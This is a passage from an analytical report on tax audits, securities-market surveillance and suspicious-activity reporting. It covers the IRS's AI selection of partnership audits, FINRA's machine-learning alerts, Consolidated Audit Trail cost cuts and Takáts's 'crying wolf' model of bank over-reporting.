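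An algorithm's performance also depends on the task. Senegal also tested an algorithm that valued buildings for property tax, and it outperformed officials. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, attribute the gap to the officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. An owner cannot easily hide the size of a building, but a firm that evades tax is trying to hide its income.

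Senegal's inspectors had some freedom over which audits to carry out, and they were less likely to carry out those the algorithm selected. Better selection is therefore of little use if inspectors do not trust it.

### What an audit brings in

Most of the revenue from an audit comes later, from the same taxpayer. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) compares the revenue from the IRS's in-person audits of returns filed from 2010 to 2014 with their full cost, including buildings, management and technology. Auditors' wages for the hours they spent on audits were only 20% of that cost. On average, each dollar the IRS spent initially brought in $2.17.

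Boning and colleagues studied whether people change their behaviour after an audit. They compared taxpayers who had faced the random audits with similar people who had not, because taxpayers whom the IRS picks for suspicious returns differ from others. The audited taxpayers paid more for all 14 years the data covered. In today's money, the additional tax was worth 3.2 times what the audit had raised. Studies in Denmark and the United Kingdom had found similar yearly effects, of 20% to 35% of the initial revenue.

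| Taxpayer's income | Average cost of an audit | Revenue at first, per dollar spent | The same for an extra audit | With later payments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 | about $5.50 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 | about $24 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 | about $36 |

An extra audit returns more than the average one because about 27% of the cost, such as central overheads, does not grow with the number of audits. The last column multiplies the extra audit's return by 4.2 because each dollar first collected is followed by $3.20 in later payments. There were too few people in the top 1% to measure their later behaviour precisely, so the two largest figures assume they respond like everyone else.

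Given these returns, it is hard to argue that the IRS was doing too many audits. Even in the bottom half, where the average audit did not quite pay for itself at first, an extra audit eventually brought in over five times its cost. When Boning and colleagues also counted the burden on the people audited, each dollar of net revenue from additional audits cost society $1.40 in the bottom half of the income distribution and $1.13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

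None of this includes the effect on people who hear about audits but do not face one. TIGTA quotes a 2002 paper in which Alan Plumley concluded that audits are "a potent tool to foster voluntary compliance". This effect is harder to measure because a change in audit rates reaches everybody at once and leaves no comparison group. It could be large, since the IRS audits very few people and everyone else can still worry about being audited.

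If most of an audit's value comes later, a model that ranks returns by what an audit will find this year uses the wrong measure. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, propose a better rule for Pakistan. For each taxpayer, they estimate how much an audit would recover immediately, how it would affect tax paid in the long run, and what it would cost.

### AI and the largest partnerships

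Large partnerships are the hardest case for the IRS, which has tried using AI on them. A US partnership pays no income tax but passes its profits to its partners, which may themselves be partnerships, in many tiers. Between the 2011 and 2023 tax years, returns from partnerships with at least 10 million dollars in assets rose from 140,577 to 334,686. The share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). That is a fall from about 3,800 audits to fewer than 340. The IRS may still audit some 2023 returns, but the rate had already fallen to 0.1% for 2019.

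Audits of complex partnerships bring in far more than they cost when they find unpaid tax. One study in which the IRS took part estimated a return of 20 dollars for every dollar spent on them. In September 2023 the IRS announced that it would use AI to help choose cases and spare compliant taxpayers needless audits.

For the 2021 tax year, the IRS's model analysed 282,884 large partnership returns and narrowed them to 1,617 of the largest. Specialists had told the model's designers which kinds of transaction were risky. Staff reviewed 150 returns more closely and chose 78 to audit, then added four connected partnerships to make 82. On average these had more than 10 billion dollars in assets.

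By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, and 33 of them, or 92%, ended in no change. That probably overstates the final rate, because no-change audits tend to finish sooner and 43 cases were still in progress. But even if every remaining case led to an adjustment, the no-change rate would be 40%, only slightly better than the 47% for all partnership audits of 2021 returns.

A no-change result does not prove that a partnership owed nothing. The IRS has trouble following transactions through the tiers to the partner who owes the tax, so an auditor may have the right partnership and still miss the underpayment. If so, a better model would not help much, and the IRS would need auditors with more time or expertise.

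Time limits also narrowed the selection. The IRS generally has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax, and its policy is not to start an audit with less than a year left. To leave enough time, staff ran the model only once, so 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023 never went through it. A partnership could escape selection just because its financial year ended late.

An IRS letter campaign shows how the deadline affected flags that were fairly good. In October 2023 the agency asked 483 partnerships to explain or correct balance sheets that did not match from one year to the next.

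| Outcome | Partnerships |
|---|---|
| Gave an explanation that the IRS accepted | 138 |
| Gave an explanation that the IRS rejected | 182 |
| Did not reply | 163 |
| Faced an audit because of the campaign | 0 |

Two agents were supposed to review each reply at the same time, but because of a staff shortage they did it one after the other. In April 2024 the IRS decided to audit none of the partnerships, because it lacked the staff and the three-year limit was approaching. TIGTA noted that this contradicted the IRS's public statements, and thought it unfair to partnerships that had spent time and money on a reply.

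The letters resolved some cases, since 29% of the partnerships gave a satisfactory explanation. But the other 345 learned that a poor answer, or none, had no consequence. Lukyanov's model, in which firms infer an inspector's capacity from missed audits, suggests that the next letter will worry them less. Unlike most backlogs, this one could not be cleared later with more staff, because the time limit for following up on the 2021 returns expired in 2025.

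### What an agency learns from its own audits

An agency that audits only the taxpayers it suspects learns nothing about the others, so its suspicions can go out of date without its noticing. Che, Kim and Mierendorff model this in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, where the risk in a group is sometimes high, for instance while a new tax scheme is circulating, and sometimes low, and the agency cannot see which. If it catches a violation, it knows that the risk is high. If it monitors and catches nothing, it becomes more confident that the risk is low. If it stops monitoring, its estimate drifts back towards the long-run average.

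Monitoring whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost does no better in the long run than ignoring the data.

Suppose that monitoring costs 10 a month, that the group does 40 of harm a month when the risk is high and nobody is watching, and that the risk is high half the time. An agency without data expects 20 of harm a month if it doesn't monitor, so it monitors constantly and pays 10. An agency with data monitors fully while it puts the chance of high risk above 25%, the level at which the expected harm without monitoring is also 10. When its estimate falls to 25%, it reduces monitoring just enough to keep the estimate there. Each unit it then saves on monitoring adds one unit of expected harm, so its total cost is still 10 a month. The data would save money only if the estimate fell below 25%, but that would take more monitoring than the policy allows.

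The agency does better if it keeps monitoring below the break-even point, because it learns from the results. The IRS's random audits do this for individual taxpayers. For partnerships, the IRS told TIGTA that it was reviewing a sample of returns in which its model had found no risk. Such reviews are easy to cut when staff are scarce, because they find little immediately and their benefit comes in later years.

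Information that arrives without monitoring also helps. Che and colleagues show that even the simple policy beats ignoring the data if witnesses, victims or private lawsuits reveal enough violations. An agency can then safely stop monitoring, since others will report when the risk returns. Tax agencies get a great deal of such information from employers and banks, but much less about what happens inside partnerships.

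The advantage also depends on secrecy. In the model, it disappears if the monitored parties can see the same data as the agency, because they then know when the agency will relax. TIGTA's published reports have long passages blacked out where they describe how the IRS's models score a return. But audit rates are public, so partnerships can see how low theirs is.

### Automatic notices

The IRS can follow up some violations with far less staff. Employers and banks report what they pay people, and software compares those figures with tax returns. If the figures differ, the IRS contacts the taxpayer and may assess more tax. When somebody files no return, the IRS can build one from the same reports. The IRS's *Compliance presence* gives the results for fiscal year 2025.

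| Programme | Cases closed | Additional tax | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 497,621 | $26.8 billion | about $54,000 |
| Matching of returns with third-party reports | 987,460 | $5.9 billion | about $6,000 |
| Returns built for people who did not file | 592,773 | $2.9 billion | about $4,900 |

The audit figure is the amount auditors recommended, which taxpayers can dispute before an appeals officer and then in court. The IRS collected only 6.5 billion dollars from audits that year, some of it from earlier cases.

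Automatic notices have kept growing while audits have shrunk. In fiscal 2025, the IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed tax returns, up from nearly 1.7 million the year before, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Matching taxpayers against third-party records works because a third party with no reason to lie has already supplied most of the proof. But it still has to compare equivalent figures, which an Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients failed to do.

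Matching tax returns against reported income is little help with partnerships. The partnership reports each partner's share of its profits, so a match only confirms that the partner copied the figure correctly. If the IRS relies more on matching because it has fewer auditors, enforcement will shift toward people whose wages someone else reports and away from those who can decide what their own records show.

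### Fewer auditors and better selection

Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion of extra funding in 2022, a chance to expand both staff and technology, then took back most of it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, examination and collection staff rose from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later, then fell to 19,612 by the end of fiscal 2025 and 17,517 by January 2026. About a third of revenue agents, who do the most complex audits, left within a year.

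While the IRS was growing, it could shift audits toward people with higher incomes. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from roughly 35,000 to 58,000 in one year (Taxgirl, 2026), while audits of people below that level fell. After the cuts, audits of both groups fell. Audit revenue dropped from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*.

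Treasury leaders told TIGTA (2025) that they expect AI to make up for some of the losses. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that technology was helping the agency target its audits, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Some evidence supports him. Treasury officials reported a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, not from audits, so the increase is a poor measure of how well the IRS chooses whom to audit. Total tax receipts also reached a record in 2025, but they depend far more on incomes than on audits.

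The IRS had 126 AI applications in its inventory by June 2025, but in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditor, called for action on skills gaps and the quality of the agency's information. Past audit cuts are not encouraging either. Boning and colleagues found that revenue per hour of audit stayed the same when the audit rate fell by 40% between the 2010 and 2014 tax years. It should have risen if the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first.

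Audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 6,786 in fiscal 2025 to 2,264 in fiscal 2026, according to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*. Better selection would have to roughly triple the average revenue per audit to keep total audit revenue from this group level.

NPR reports that partnership audits fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025. Because 47% of audits led to no change in the return, even perfect selection could only raise the productive share from 53% to 100%. The IRS would still complete fewer than half as many productive audits as before. It might recover more than half as much money if the model also found larger underpayments, which is the best argument for ranking returns by expected underpayment.

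The limit is tighter for deterrence, which depends on the risk each underpaying partnership faces. Suppose one large partnership in ten underpays. If the IRS audits 0.1% of large partnerships and every audit finds an underpayer, an underpayer's risk of audit is still only 1%, and by Becker's condition the penalty would have to be 100 times the gain. The IRS had planned to raise the audit rate to 1% for the 2026 tax year, which would have raised the highest possible risk to 10%. It now says it will have to reassess that goal, and a House spending bill would cut its enforcement budget from nearly $5 billion to $3.6 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*.

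## Surveillance of securities markets

Brokers and exchanges send US securities regulators records of almost every order to buy or sell shares on an exchange. Software searches these records for insider trading (trading on important information that the public does not have) and market manipulation (trading meant to mislead others about a share's price or the demand for it). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises more than 3,200 brokerage firms under federal law, does most of this work.

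### From an order to a settlement

Suppose a trader wants to sell 50,000 shares priced at $10. He places large orders to buy at $9.99 that he plans to cancel. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, so he sells at $10.03 on another exchange and cancels his orders. He makes an extra $1,500 in a few seconds and can repeat this all day. Traders call this spoofing. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC charged a California resident with making about $234,000 from spoofing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

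If a trader cancels orders on one exchange and makes an ordinary sale on another, neither exchange would notice the pattern from its own records. FINRA therefore merges the data before searching it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *AI Will Transform Surveillance Programs Eventually* (2019). In *Advancing FINRA’s Mission With AI*, its chief executive, Robert Cook, writes that FINRA monitors trading under contract for 26 organisations that run 35 exchanges.

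If the orders resemble a known pattern, the software alerts an analyst. Honest traders often cancel orders, so the analyst has to judge whether these cancellations were part of a plan. FINRA could discipline the trader's broker for poor supervision, but it has no authority over the trader, who is only a customer, so it refers him to the SEC. SEC investigators collect his messages and question him because they need to prove that he never meant to buy. If the evidence is strong, he will probably settle, giving up the profit and paying a penalty without a trial.

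The table gives official figures for these stages, taken from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, the SEC's results and, for the last two rows, Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026).

| Stage | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Market events that FINRA processes | 716 billion a day | 2024 |
| Alerts | absent from FINRA's yearly statistics | |
| FINRA's market-abuse referrals to the SEC and other agencies | 1,369 | 2024 |
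| Tips, complaints and referrals to the SEC from all sources | 53,753 | fiscal 2025 |
| SEC matters closed without a case | 1,095 | fiscal 2025 |
| New ("standalone") SEC cases of every type | 303 | fiscal 2025 |
| SEC insider-trading cases | 31 | fiscal 2025 |
| SEC manipulation cases | 15 | fiscal 2025 |

An event is a single order, cancellation, quote or trade, so one burst of spoofing can produce hundreds. Over a year, FINRA made about one referral for every 130 billion events. The SEC brought 46 insider-trading and manipulation cases, about one for every 30 referrals. That ratio is rough because other agencies receive some of the referrals, several referrals may concern the same scheme, and some of the cases probably began with a tip.

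More data has not led to more referrals. Between 2020 and 2024, daily events more than doubled, from 315 billion to 716 billion, while referrals fell from 1,781 to 1,369. Some of the growth in events may come from more detailed reporting, and more market activity does not necessarily mean more misconduct. Referrals could have fallen because analysts got better at discarding false alarms, or because they missed more misconduct.

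### The Consolidated Audit Trail

FINRA's software relies on the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that tracks each order in US shares and options from the broker to its execution or cancellation. In 2012, the SEC required the industry to build it, after officials had needed months to reconstruct the trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The industry has spent more than $500 million building it, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

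The Consolidated Audit Trail is also expensive to run, with an original 2025 budget of about $249 million, according to an SEC order. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the system, and that September the SEC let the operators scale back some of the system's requirements, as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reported. CAT LLC (2025), the company that runs the database, expected this to lower the yearly cloud-hosting bill from $103.2 million to $74.8 million.

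The SEC went further in March 2026, allowing operators to delete data more than three years old and take longer to process new data (RegAlert, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs*, 2026). Operators may also delete customer data, and a spending cap requires formal approval for most costly additions (FindKnowDo, *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*). The 2026 budget is about $156 million, 37% below the original 2025 budget. One critic predicts "death by a thousand cuts" (quoted in FTF News, *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*).

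The deletions probably do more damage to investigations than to alerts. Software searching this week's orders does not need data from four years ago, but an investigator might, since the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty. In one case from the fiscal 2025 results, a jury found in September 2025 that Steven Gallagher had manipulated shares by promoting them on Twitter while selling his own. His scheme ran from December 2019 to October 2021, and the SEC charged him in 2021, so it could have copied the records in time. It could not do that for the early records of a scheme that nobody suspected until its fourth year. Without customer data, staff may also have to ask a broker who placed an order, which slows the review of each alert.

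### Fewer SEC cases

The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, and the number fell again in fiscal 2026. The 2026 figures below come from SEC (2026), and the enforcement budgets come from Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
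|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone cases | 303 | 235 |
| Follow-on cases, such as barring people already convicted | 69 | 113 |
| Actions against companies late with their filings | 84 | none listed |
| Money ordered, headline | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Money ordered, adjusted | $2.7 billion | $860 million |
| Money returned to investors | $262 million | $731 million |
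| Enforcement budget | $694 million | about $607 million |

Most of the fall in the total comes from routine cases about late filings, so standalone cases are a better guide. They fell by 30% in fiscal 2025 and another 22% in 2026, from roughly 430 to 235 in two years. The headline sums are also a poor guide, because a single judgment over an old Ponzi scheme accounts for $14.9 billion of the 2025 figure, and EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026) notes that the SEC may not collect everything that courts order.

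The SEC asked Congress for 4,101 full-time positions for fiscal 2026, down from the 4,548 approved the year before (Prentice and Gillison, 2025, *US SEC lays out plan to keep budget flat, lower staff levels*). The Enforcement Division was due to shrink to about 83% of its fiscal 2024 size. For 2027 the agency is seeking 4,177 staff, 3.8% more than in 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*.

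Standalone cases fell by about 45% in two years, much more than staff did, so the staff shortage explains only part of the drop. The agency's new leaders say they chose to bring fewer cases and to concentrate on fraud, which takes longer to prove. They also say the previous leadership rushed cases before the presidential inauguration in January 2025, which would have inflated that year's count. The law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) interprets the latest results as a message to staff to open more cases that fit the new priorities.

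One policy the SEC's new leaders criticise is the pursuit of firms that failed to preserve work messages their employees sent on private apps. Since fiscal 2022 the SEC had brought 95 such cases and won $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per case. The current Commission says the cases identified no direct harm to investors. An overstretched regulator may be tempted to bring such cases because it is far easier to prove that messages are missing than that a spoofer intended to cancel his orders. But messages are often the best proof of intent, so a firm that loses them makes real fraud harder to punish.

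Tips, complaints and referrals to the SEC rose by nearly 19% in fiscal 2025, to a record. The agency received about 105 of them for every standalone case in fiscal 2024 and 177 in fiscal 2025. King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* counted only seven insider-trading and six manipulation cases in the first half of fiscal 2026.

The SEC can sometimes act before it has proved a case. In fiscal 2026 it suspended trading in 13 securities or groups of securities of Asia-based companies because it suspected manipulation. A suspension lasts up to ten business days, but it can interrupt a scheme whose organisers are beyond the SEC's reach. Like Brazil's remote embargoes, it doesn't require finding the culprit first, though it also stops honest shareholders from selling.

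### Machine learning and false positives

Abuse is so rare among billions of events that even accurate surveillance software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose the software checks 10 million accounts a day, 100 of which are manipulating the market. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one lawful account in a thousand, analysts get about 10,000 false alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of all alerts are real. For half the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about nine lawful accounts in a million.

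FINRA used to rely mainly on fixed rules, such as flagging a large order that the trader cancels within a set time. A manipulator who guesses the limits can stay just outside them. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), a podcast interview with two of its officials, describes how FINRA replaced 11 rule-based patterns with eight deep-learning models, which learn from examples. Its staff looked for ways to chart trading data so that a person could recognise manipulation at a glance, reasoning that a model could then learn to recognise it too.

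People review everything the models flag, and data scientists use the results to retrain the models. Exchanges and other regulators can also send in examples of new tricks, so FINRA does not have to write a new rule for each one. In Jin and colleagues' terms, this speeds up recognition after a redesign. But examples are scarce, and most presumably involve abuse that someone had already noticed. Like the IRS with its random audits, FINRA could have analysts review a random sample of trading that no model flagged.

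It is unclear whether precision improved. The officials said the new process was more efficient but gave no false-positive rates. Four years earlier, an official had told Markets Media (*FINRA Taps AI to Stop Mini Manipulation*, 2018) that FINRA's software was producing "better and better exceptions", but also gave no figures. FINRA's technology chief told WatersTechnology that he wanted machine learning to spare staff the "redundant, low-value work of invalidating false positives". Referral counts do not settle the question either, since they rose to 1,935 in 2023, the year after the announcement, and then fell to their lowest level in five years.

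European regulators are at an earlier stage with some of these tools. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, leaving difficult judgments to specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI because regulators are shorter of review capacity than of alerts. Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reported that the head of ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, has described both ambitions for AI and obstacles to adopting it.

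The best-documented complaints about false positives come from the firms that do their own monitoring. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of institutions still faced large volumes of alerts, and false positives had not meaningfully improved since 2024 despite higher spending on AI. Shield, which sells surveillance software, paid for the survey and says its own product cuts unhelpful alerts to about a third and triples the number worth escalating. Shield benefits if other systems seem to fail and its own seems to work, so neither finding is strong evidence. Still, the lack of progress is awkward for an industry that has been selling AI as the solution.

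### What deters manipulators and insiders

The effects of surveillance are hard to separate from those of enforcement, because countries tend to improve both together. *Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015) studied 22 stock exchanges from 2003 to 2011. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had fewer suspected cases of insider trading, but the profit per case was higher. Perhaps surveillance deterred small offenders, while those with the most to gain carried on. These results cannot be attributed to the technology alone, because the study examined surveillance together with the rules.

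Bhattacharya and Daouk found in *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002) that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. Introducing a law did not change the return that investors demanded for holding a country's shares, but that return fell significantly after the first prosecution. This suggests that investors trusted the market more once somebody had enforced the law. Countries that prosecute may also be improving in other ways, though the study controlled for several of these.

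Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready (2017) found that share prices moved less ahead of takeover and earnings news when SEC enforcement was more intense, a sign that fewer insiders were trading early. In *Stock Price Manipulation* (2014), Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices and that regulators detect and prosecute only a small fraction of these cases. They also found that the regulator's budget strongly affects both manipulation and its detection. Neither study tests the latest AI models, but together they give a reason to worry about cutting regulators' budgets while improving their software.

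US law allows a civil penalty of up to three times an insider's profit, on top of giving back the profit. If those were the only sanctions, Becker's condition would require a sanction probability above 25% to deter a risk-neutral trader. The actual chance is probably far lower for most schemes, so much of the deterrence must come from the threat of prison and the loss of a career.

### Why fewer alerts go to waste

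The securities system follows up on alerts better than Brazil's system for monitoring forest clearing, where for years officials took no recorded action on almost all alerts. This is partly because brokerage firms must monitor their own customers and employees and investigate what they find. The firms pay for the reviewers, and FINRA can penalise them for doing the job badly. This moves much of the burden of false positives from the regulator to the industry. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that FINRA continues to find poorly tuned alerts, narrow reviews and weak records at firms. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that some firms are testing AI agents to handle the alerts.

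Standard data also helps, because every broker reports orders in the same format and the records can themselves serve as evidence in court. In Surat, by contrast, an inspector had to prove again what the sensor had already measured. Trading records still do not prove intent, so insider-trading and spoofing cases need a lot of staff time even after the data has identified a suspect.

Large settlements make it worthwhile to pursue even a few cases. The SEC won an adjusted $2.7 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly four times its enforcement budget, although the ratio fell to about 1.4 in fiscal 2026. The money goes to harmed investors or the Treasury, so winning more does not automatically pay for more investigators. But the amounts at stake give defendants a reason to settle, which saves the SEC a trial.

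FINRA's ability to review everything its models flag is weak evidence that its oversight is keeping up, because FINRA also decides how sensitive the models are. If analysts can review 500 alerts a day, FINRA can set the threshold so that the models produce about 500. That prevents a backlog, but no one reviews the cases just below the threshold. FINRA could show how much abuse the system misses by publishing the number of alerts, the share that led to a referral, and the results of a random check of cases below the threshold.

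## Backlogs of bank reports, platform tips and consumer complaints

FINRA can limit how many alerts its software produces, but many public agencies cannot control how many reports they receive. Banks report suspicious payments, online platforms report images of child sexual abuse, and members of the public complain about lenders, landlords and councils. Software has made all of these reports and complaints easier to produce, and the agencies have struggled to keep up.

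### From a payment to a suspicious activity report

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires financial institutions to file reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000, but must use their judgment to decide when to file a suspicious activity report. For example, a bank might file one if a customer deposits $9,500 in cash four days in a row, because the pattern suggests that the customer is trying to avoid a currency transaction report.

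Software searches for such patterns and gives each transaction a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts an employee, who investigates the transaction and files a report if it still seems suspicious. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (Bhatt and Sharma, 2026) treats the threshold as a trade-off between missed illicit transactions and false alarms, and assumes that a miss is 10 or 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 25 times as bad, a bank with accurate scores should flag any transaction with more than a 3.8% (1 in 26) chance of being illicit. About 25 of every 26 alerts near that threshold will then be false, even though the bank is acting sensibly.

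The best threshold also changes over time. Bhatt and Sharma tested a model on 46,564 Bitcoin transactions, in which the illicit share fell from 14.3% in the early periods to 5.3% in the later ones. Although the model looked accurate in standard tests, a fixed threshold set on past data often produced about twice the losses of the best threshold for the period.

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would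 have cut the number of these reports by at least 90% a year. Europol estimated in 2017 that investigators in Europe followed up about one in ten suspicious transaction reports.

Critics and defenders of the US system draw opposite conclusions from the same data. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) estimates that all the reports filed in fiscal 2025 started only about 275 criminal investigations by the IRS. This comparison is too harsh, because the 275 covers only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Adding those that began with other filings brings the total to about 308. The IRS is also only one of the 464 agencies with access to FinCEN's search tool. Still, even 20 times as many investigations would be few compared with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

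FinCEN argues that a report can be useful without starting a case. IRS criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, and in 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect was already the subject of at least one filing. On this view, the reports are an archive that investigators search once they have a suspect. The argument is fair, but the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 66.8% of the main suspects had a cash report, and many honest business owners have one too. An archive also helps mostly after a crime has come to light some other way, so it does little to raise the chance of catching a launderer nobody suspects.

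### The "crying wolf" model

Becker's analysis favours high fines when enforcement capacity is short. The economist Előd Takáts reached a different conclusion about banks, because a bank that fails to report a crime usually hasn't committed it. His *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) shows how fines for failing to report can lead banks to report so much that the reports become useless.

In the model, a bank handles a transaction that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right, and it then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

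Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal marks 180 transactions as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are lawful. It misses ten laundering transactions among the other 820. The government can carry out 100 investigations. If the bank reports only the 180, the government does best in the model by investigating 90 of them and ten of the other 820, which catches about 45 launderers.

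If the bank leaves one of the 820 unreported, there is a 1 in 82 chance that the transaction is laundering and a 1 in 82 chance that the government investigates it, so the chance of a fine is about 1 in 6,700. If filing a report costs $100, leaving the transaction out is cheaper if the fine is below about $672,000. With a higher fine, the bank protects itself by reporting all 1,000. The government then knows no more than if it had received no reports, and 100 investigations catch ten launderers.

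A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $20 a transaction, the bank will monitor and report as the government wants only if the fine is at least about $35,000.

| Fine for an unreported case of laundering | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Launderers caught by 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About $35,000 to $672,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 45 |
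| Above about $672,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

Takáts calls this rise and fall an information Laffer curve, after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue. Banks keep filing more reports as fines rise, so an agency that judged them by the number of reports would think the highest fines worked best.

The danger grows as reports become cheaper to file. If software cuts the cost of filing from $100 to $10 and monitoring still costs $20, the largest fine that produces useful reports drops to about $67,000. A $100,000 fine, which used to work, would now make the bank report every transaction. Once filing costs less than about $2.80, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is also large enough to make it report everything. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably lower reporting costs. AI may also cut the cost of monitoring, and if both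 costs fell in proportion, a range of fines would still work, but they would be smaller.

His main remedies are smaller fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $90 fee on a report that costs $10 to write would restore the original range. The fee makes the bank pay for the harm that an extra report does to all the others. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so they would not pay more overall but would still have a reason to hold back weak reports. Takáts also suggests exempting banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period. He argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more, a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the old fine becomes too strong.

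His evidence from the United States fits the model but does not prove it. Fines rose sharply after 1996 and reports grew every year, but federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Prosecutions can also fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

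*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This need not contradict Takáts. In his model, stronger pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, and the fines Italian banks faced may have been below it.

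The model also assumes that a report carries no information beyond its existence. Real reports include an explanation, so software that reads them could separate the strong from the weak and undo some of the damage. But the software can use only what the bank wrote, and a bank that files to protect itself has little reason to write much. The Egmont Group is an international network of the units that receive these reports. Its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) lists defensive or poor reports among the obstacles that keep some of those units from producing useful intelligence.

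The United States still mainly penalizes firms for failing to report suspicious activity. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties on three firms, including TD Bank, in fiscal 2025. Germany has come closer to penalizing firms for unfounded reports. Its financial regulator, BaFin, sanctioned a payment company for poor monitoring and cited the "unsubstantiated" reports it regularly filed, according to White & Case's *“Unsubstantiated” suspicious transaction reports*. The same reasoning would apply to any law that fined companies for failing to report AI incidents.

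### The backlog at Germany's financial intelligence unit

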